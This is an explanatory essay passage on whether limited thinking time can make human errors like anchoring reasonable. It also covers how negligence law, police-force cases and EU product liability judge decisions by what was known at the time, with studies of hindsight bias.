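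The method can also show where people fall short. In planning tasks, participants achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. When judging which way a set of dots was moving, people collected too much information before answering. Nobody would blame them for this, but they could earn more points by answering sooner. The excuse reading has no obvious use for such advice about how to think. Lieder and Griffiths suggest teaching people simple shortcuts that suit their limits, whereas earlier training programmes taught the rules of logic and probability.

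In a summary of his dissertation, Lieder (2020) says he refutes the predominant view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. Lieder and Griffiths more cautiously say it is too early to know how close people come to the best use of their resources. The bus experiments support the cautious view, because they show that people respond sensibly to costs but not that people stop at the best point.

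### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

A researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs could make almost any behaviour look optimal. They could explain why Maya stops at 140 by assuming that she finds thinking unpleasant, or why she doesn't adjust at all by assuming that she finds it very unpleasant.

*Resource-rational analysis* appeared with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom raised this worry. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that anything can count as a limit. Explanations of memory use one kind of limit and explanations of decisions use another, so the result may be a set of just-so stories. They propose using a single kind throughout, the amount of information a mental system can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus add that in the extreme case the claim is empty, because a brain's structure limits everything it does.

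Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits really are different from others, such as a shortage of time and a shortage of memory. As a safeguard, they say researchers should ideally measure how fast people think and how much they can remember in separate tests before using those limits to explain an error. If researchers have to estimate a cost from the behaviour itself, they should judge the model by whether it predicts other behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths admit that such measurements are difficult, which can make their models hard to refute in practice.

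Suppose researchers measured Maya's adjustments in a separate task and found that each took two seconds and halved her error. They could then use the original penalties to predict that she would stop at 170. If she kept stopping at 140, she would lose 48p each time instead of 34p. Anyone who still called this the best use of her resources would have to name another cost and show that it also affected her in a different task.

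The explanation of anchoring would be in doubt if people adjusted just as much however heavily time and errors were penalised, or if costs measured in one task repeatedly failed to predict behaviour in others. In the bus experiments, people's adjustments did vary with the penalties, but the experiments did not test predictions across tasks. The penalties were fixed in advance, which left less room to invent an explanation than when errors are explained afterwards.

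In their response to the commentaries, Lieder and Griffiths describe the assumption that people use their resources well as a tool for finding good models. They accept that people can be far from rational in some situations, so a single failed prediction doesn't discredit the method. But its successes show only that it is useful, not that people do use their resources well. Lieder and Griffiths also say that a shortcut can serve as a standard for judging human reasoning only once researchers have established the limits behind it. By that test, the conclusion that anchoring is reasonable is still provisional.

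### Errors that limits do not seem to explain

Even when the costs of time and errors are set correctly, people may not make the best use of their time and knowledge. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people think carelessly about subjects such as astronomy because such mistakes rarely harm them. Davis and Marcus respond that people also make mistakes with serious consequences. People drive drunk, hundreds have died taking selfies in dangerous places, and some parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord.

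Lieder and Griffiths reply that the standard applies to a way of thinking across all the situations a person meets. A good way of thinking will sometimes produce a terrible decision, and choosing the ideal amount of thought every time would take too much thought. This is a fair answer to a single accident, just as one letter in the wrong bin does not show that the mail sorter runs a bad program. It is less convincing about drunk driving, which a simple rule would prevent.

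They also suggest that human memory may be close to the best possible for the environments in which people evolved, where remembering faces mattered more than remembering ten-digit numbers. That might explain why people forget passport numbers, but it doesn't show that their habits are reasonable now, since a program can be best for one stream of letters and a poor choice for another.

Eric Mandelbaum and three colleagues describe errors that seem to go in the wrong direction. In one experiment, participants lifted a 250-gram box alone and then together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the single box felt heavier than all three together. In another, from 1975, believers who accepted new evidence against the divine birth of Jesus came to believe more strongly that his birth was divine. Running out of time might explain why people change their minds too little, but it does not obviously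 explain why they would move in the opposite direction.

Lieder and Griffiths answer the first example with a small model. In the model, people use imprecise impressions to estimate the volume and density of what they lift, adjust both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them to estimate weight. With suitable assumptions about the typical values, the single box seems heavier. However, they built the model to reproduce an illusion they already knew about, so by their own rule it still has to predict something else.

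For the second example, they cite earlier models in which evidence can make people disagree more. Mandelbaum and his colleagues had already argued that such models rely on people distrusting the source, whereas these believers had accepted the evidence. Judging by the published exchange, the objection stands. Some human errors may be unreasonable, and a defender of two standards can accept this and still hold that others are reasonable.

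### Whether logic sets the standard for people

Philosophers were arguing about which standard of rationality applies to people well before anyone proposed a resource-rational model of anchoring. In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Edward Stein uses "standard picture" for the view that being rational means reasoning by principles based on logic, probability theory and similar rules. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments seem to show that people fall short of this standard. Some philosophers, such as L. Jonathan Cohen, replied that no experiment could show people to be irrational, because the rules of good reasoning ultimately come from human judgements about how to reason well. Stein rejects that reply and concludes that whether people are rational is a question for science.

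Christopher Cherniak criticized the standard picture on different grounds in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). The most direct way for someone to check whether just 138 independent beliefs are consistent is a truth table, with a row for each way in which the beliefs could be true or false. The table would need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak pointed out that even a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years.

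Cherniak proposed that a rational person must make some, but not all, of the inferences that would be useful to her. She must make some because a person who never drew any conclusions from her beliefs would hardly count as having beliefs. This requirement is very weak and doesn't specify how many inferences are enough. One answer, from resource-rational analysis, is to make those whose expected benefit outweighs the time and effort they take.

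Matteo Colombo, another of the commentators, asks why anyone ought to meet such a standard. Lieder and Griffiths say expected utility theory justifies it, because the best shortcuts are those that achieve the most for a person within her limits. Colombo doubts that the usual arguments for that theory, including Dutch book arguments, apply to limited reasoners. He also notes that if people need shortcuts for choosing shortcuts, somebody has to say how far from the best people can be before they count as irrational, which nobody has done for anchoring.

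Even if Maya stopped at exactly the right point, a philosopher could say that she would be unjustified in believing that there are 170 people in the hall. Her evidence supports 180, and she ended at 170 only because she started low and stopped when more thought was no longer worth the time.

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* offers a way to accept this without condemning the shortcut. He applies bounded standards to inquiry, which includes decisions about what to investigate, which method to use and when to stop. On his view, the reasons for and against an inquiry come from its likely consequences, including the effort it takes. He judges the rationality of the resulting belief separately, so a rational inquiry can end in an irrational belief.

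So Maya was right to stop after three adjustments and could reasonably answer 170. But like someone asked about a far digit of π, she should not believe her answer outright. Because she knows that she started from last week's attendance and stopped early, she should believe only that the number is probably near 170, and more likely above it than below.

The people who watched the wheel of fortune were worse off if they did not notice its effect on them, because they could hardly allow for it. A wider range of estimates might also have shifted with the wheel.

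## Courts judging decisions by what was known at the time

A court may have to judge a decision years after it led to an injury, when everyone knows about the harm and experts can explain how it happened. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Judges have had to decide how much of the knowledge gained since the decision they may use in assessing that care.

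### The cracked ampoules

On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. They sued, and the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided their claims in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954).

The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules whose outsides were not sterile, so a needle that touched the glass could carry germs into the patient's spine. To prevent this, the hospital's senior anaesthetist had begun soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and a colleague adopted the method. The colleague knew phenol would be extremely dangerous if it leaked in through a crack, so he examined each ampoule before using it. He did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see or feel. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped through such cracks into both men's ampoules.

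Competent anaesthetists did not generally know about this danger in 1947. A textbook first warned the profession in Britain in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." All three judges agreed that the anaesthetist had not been negligent. Denning added that a hospital that kept using the method after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

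The correct answer to "Is it safe to store the ampoules in phenol?" was "no" in both 1947 and 1954. The judges accepted this but also applied a second standard, under which the practice was reasonable in 1947 and negligent in 1954. That standard settled who deserved blame and also set out what hospitals now had to do.

The men's lawyers argued that some hospitals already added a strong dye to the phenol, which would have made a leak obvious, and that the anaesthetist only had to ask a nurse to do the same. He had never heard of the precaution. Lord Justice Morris said the court should consider what he knew or ought reasonably to have known, so his ignorance alone would not have excused him. The defence succeeded because the ordinary competent anaesthetist had no reason to suspect invisible cracks either.

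### Which limits count

The meningitis example left unclear whether a judge should allow for the doctor's tiredness as well as her lack of time. Courts have had to settle similar questions. *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints, concerned a farmer who built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for five weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyer argued that he was not negligent if he had honestly used his best judgement. The court disagreed. It said that people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet, so it asked what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

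The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this approach in 1881. He wrote that someone born hasty and awkward may deserve forgiveness in heaven, but his accidents are just as troublesome to his neighbours as if he had been careless. Holmes made an exception for obvious physical limits, such as blindness, but a person with such a limit still has to allow for it. In a 1942 Pennsylvania case, a blind salesman who fell into a trench could not recover damages because he had gone out without a cane, a guide dog or a companion.

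Holmes's awkward man can do his best and still be negligent, so a person can be found negligent without deserving moral blame. This is hard to explain on the excuse reading, because poor judgement that a person cannot help looks like a good excuse. The two-standard reading can explain it if "reasonable" means reasonable for a competent person, not for the particular person being judged. Courts usually take lack of time into account because it would have limited a competent person too.

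### Sudden emergencies

The 1941 New York case *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* is a well-known example of a decision made under pressure. According to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*, a study guide for law students, an armed robber chased by his victim got into a taxi and ordered the driver to take him away. The driver jumped out and left the taxi running. The taxi mounted the pavement and injured a pedestrian. The court decided that the driver was not negligent.

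American courts call the general rule the sudden-emergency doctrine. The West Virginia Judiciary (2023) quotes a version from a 1965 case, under which a person who does not act in the wisest way because he has no time to reflect is not negligent if he takes the care a reasonably prudent person would take in like circumstances. The Louisiana Supreme Court (1955) similarly said that a person in sudden danger is not negligent for missing a better method that he might see on later reflection.

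The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. According to a passage from the second Restatement, quoted in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (Arizona, 1997), an unfortunate choice is not necessarily improper, even if the person should not have made the same choice given enough time to consider its effects. This fits the two-standard reading, in which the court finds the choice proper for the time available rather than forgiving an improper one. Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) likewise treats an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response as one of the circumstances in deciding whether someone acted as a reasonably careful person would.

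Some judges worry that a separate rule for emergencies makes juries too lenient. In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), the Colorado Supreme Court told trial judges to stop giving juries a special instruction on emergencies. Under the ordinary instruction, jurors already consider what a reasonably careful person would have done "under the same or similar circumstances", which include any emergency. A second instruction could suggest that a driver in an emergency did not have to be as careful. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has advised against calling an emergency a "defence", as the law firm Marshall Dennehey reports in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds Sudden Emergency Doctrine No Longer "Defense"*. That word suggests that the driver fell short of the standard but had a good answer to the complaint, which is closer to the excuse reading.

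*Cordas* may belong with the excuse reading, even though the court described the driver's conduct as reasonable. One test is whether anybody could sensibly have recommended the conduct in advance. A good teacher in 1947 could have recommended the phenol method, with a careful check for cracks, but a taxi company could hardly train its drivers to abandon running cabs near pedestrians. If the danger to the pedestrians was greater than the danger to the driver, he took an unreasonable risk, and the court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay in the car with a gunman. He might have done the same with more time to think.

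#### People trained for emergencies

A reasonably careful passer-by who finds someone unconscious might only call an ambulance and wait, but a paramedic who did the same would be negligent. The third Restatement treats a person's above-average skills and knowledge as circumstances to consider when judging whether they were reasonably careful. A professional may also have practised for an emergency that would astonish most people. For example, few midwives often see the umbilical cord slip out ahead of the baby, but they know that it can happen and that they will have to act quickly.

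Courts allow for the pressure on professionals. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), Lord Justice Mustill of the English Court of Appeal said that judges should not be quick to find negligence when someone in an emergency has to do too many things at once and gets one wrong. But the court refused to lower the standard because a junior doctor lacked experience. He had to meet the standard of his post, partly by asking a senior colleague for help when he needed it.

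Under these rules, a court would compare the emergency doctor who said "bacteria" with a competent emergency doctor who had one minute, not with the specialist who had a week or with a passer-by.

### Decisions made before the emergency

The sudden-emergency doctrine does not protect people who caused the emergency themselves. In *Bedor*, a driver named Johnson slid on a patch of ice on a Colorado road and hit an oncoming car. He knew that ice might be there, and the evidence conflicted on whether he had been speeding or drunk. The judge instructed the jury on the doctrine, and the jury found that Johnson had not been negligent. The Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial, concerned that jurors might have thought he was driving negligently before he reached the ice but cleared him because the ice was not his fault.

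What Johnson did in the last second may have been the best anyone could do by then, but he had also chosen how fast to approach a place where he knew ice formed. A court can judge both decisions by what he knew when he made them, so it can criticise his earlier driving without using hindsight.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the east coast of the United States when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers. Their masters would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners because they had sent the tugs out without working receivers, which made the tugs unfit for the voyage. Most tug owners had not yet fitted radios, but reliable receivers were cheap, and Hand thought that a whole industry could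 be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Fifteen years later, Hand put the reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case in Open Casebook's *The Fault Standard* about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to look after it. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

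B < P × L

Suppose a radio costs $50 a year and a barge with its cargo is worth $20,000. If going without the radio adds 1% to the yearly chance of losing the barge, the expected loss is $200 and the owner should buy the radio. If it adds only 0.1%, the expected loss is $20 and the owner does not need to. The formula has the same structure as the treatment threshold in the Protos example, and P should be the probability that a careful owner would have estimated before the voyage.

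*The T.J. Hooper* and *Roe* had different outcomes because the defendants knew different things, even though some tugs carried radios in 1928 just as some hospitals used dye in 1947. Every tug owner knew gales could sink barges and could see how a forecast would help, whereas the Chesterfield anaesthetist did not know there was a danger that his inspection would miss.

The tug case also helps decide whether to take a reasoner's limits as given. A master without a radio might have acted reasonably on what he could see of the weather, while the owner acted unreasonably in sending him out without one. Similarly, a court could find that the emergency doctor used her minute well but that the hospital should have employed a second doctor. In both cases, the court takes as given only the limits that the party being judged could not have changed at the time.

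### Split-second decisions by police

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer thought this looked suspicious and stopped the car. In the confusion that followed, officers handcuffed Graham, and he suffered a broken foot and other injuries.

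In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that judges must assess police use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They must take into account that officers often have to make split-second judgements in tense and uncertain conditions. The officer's intentions, good or bad, do not affect whether the force was lawful. Like Holmes's account of negligence, this test separates reasonableness from moral blame and fits the two-standard reading.

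Some lower courts thought the reference to split-second judgements meant they should consider only the moment when the officer faced the threat. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* in 2025. In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the sill of the moving car. About two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life.

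Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Barnes* that a court cannot consider all the circumstances if it wears "chronological blinders". Earlier events may show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as a threat or as harmless. *Graham* excludes information that the officer could not have had, but Felix knew the reason for the stop and what had happened during it when he fired, so considering those facts does not rely on hindsight.

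The Court did not decide whether Felix's decision to jump onto the car, which put him in danger, should count against him. In *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017), it had rejected a rule that made otherwise reasonable force unlawful because the officers had provoked the confrontation by violating the Constitution earlier. It said that people could still seek damages for the earlier violation. The law on self-created emergencies therefore remains less settled for police force than for negligence.

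A different rule, qualified immunity, is closer to the excuse reading. A court can find that an officer used unreasonable force and still refuse to award damages against him, because no earlier decision had clearly established that force of that kind was unlawful. The officer's conduct is wrong by the legal standard, and the state of the law at the time only protects him from having to pay. (A court may also grant immunity without deciding whether the force was reasonable.)

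### Liability without fault

The two men paralysed at Chesterfield received no damages. Denning said that making hospitals pay for everything that went wrong would lead doctors to think more about their own safety than about their patients. But somebody has to bear the cost of an injury, and the basic question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, is whether the victim or someone else bears it. Under strict liability, a person or company may have to pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

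In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. On the reasoning in *Roe*, supplying the blood might not have been negligent. The judge nevertheless held the authority liable under the strict rules for defective products, because the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, whether or not the authority could have avoided the infections.

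Those rules came from a European directive of 1985. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A later, safer product does not by itself make an earlier one defective, so the standard depends partly on when the product went on sale.

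Under the directive, manufacturers are still not liable if they prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or into service, or while it was under their control. The period of control matters for software, because a company that can send out updates may still control a program years after selling it.

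Suppose a company sells software for an insulin pump in January 2027 and continues to update it. In June 2028 researchers publish a way to find a dangerous fault that nobody could have discovered before. The company may be able to use the defence if the fault injured a patient in March 2028, but the defence should fail if the injury happened in September 2028 and the company had not corrected the fault.

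The defence is much stricter than the test in *Roe*, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than on what a competent manufacturer would usually know. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the European Court of Justice confirmed that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. But a small company that reasonably overlooked an article in a leading international journal could not rely on the defence.

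Not all member states have to offer the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for every product, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Countries may keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exceptions, but only for specific categories of product and only if the exceptions are proportionate and serve a public interest.

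The defence resembles the excuse reading in form, because the product is still defective and the manufacturer only escapes liability. However, the defence does not depend on how much blame the manufacturer deserves. If a country removes it, a manufacturer can be liable for a fault that nobody could have discovered. That liability determines who pays for the injury and does not imply that the decision to sell the product was unreasonable.

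### Whether people can ignore the outcome

*Roe* and *Graham* require judges and jurors to set aside what they have since learned, and experiments suggest this is hard. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

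Apart from relieving pain, the operation gave him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, compared with 10 without it. The students read the same description, ending in either success or the man's death. They rated each decision on a scale from −30 to 30, on which −10 meant "incorrect, but not unreasonable" and −30 meant "incorrect and inexcusable". This scale combines the three ideas that the readings in the introduction separate. Across the studies, students rated decisions or the thinking behind them more favourably when the outcome was good, even though they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

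The first of these studies had only 20 participants. In 2023 Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues published a replication with 692 participants recruited online and found the same effect. Participants who said that outcomes should not matter still tended to rate decisions more highly when the outcomes were good.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski studied a problem closer to the one a court faces. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked others, who knew that a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent in not paying for it. Both groups saw similar evidence and were told to favour the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the people looking ahead thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of those looking back found the city negligent. Warning another group about hindsight made no significant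 difference.

Some of the change in people's estimates could have been rational, because a flood is evidence about how likely floods are. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood was either 2% or 14%, with both equally likely. Her average estimate is 8%, which is below the threshold. By Bayes' theorem, a flood makes the higher figure seven times as likely as the lower one and raises her average estimate to 12.5%. She should use 12.5% to decide whether the city should take the precaution next year. But if the city had only the original evidence, she should use 8% to judge whether it was negligent, and it is hard to set the new estimate aside for that question.

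More recent experiments suggest that knowing the outcome distorts judgements of how likely it was. In ten studies with 2,043 participants, published in 2023, Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń found that people who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable, and therefore judged the person who caused it to be more negligent. They tested three ways to reduce the effect, and some worked well. Professional judges may do better on some questions. Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich reported in 2011 that judges deciding whether police had enough evidence to justify a search ruled much the same whether or not they knew what the search had found.

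Evidence from before the accident can help, because hindsight cannot have altered it. In *Roe*, the court could rely on the date of the textbook and on testimony about what anaesthetists generally knew in 1947. A record of what other people did at the time is useful for the same reason, but a court may decide that most of them were careless too, as in the tug case.
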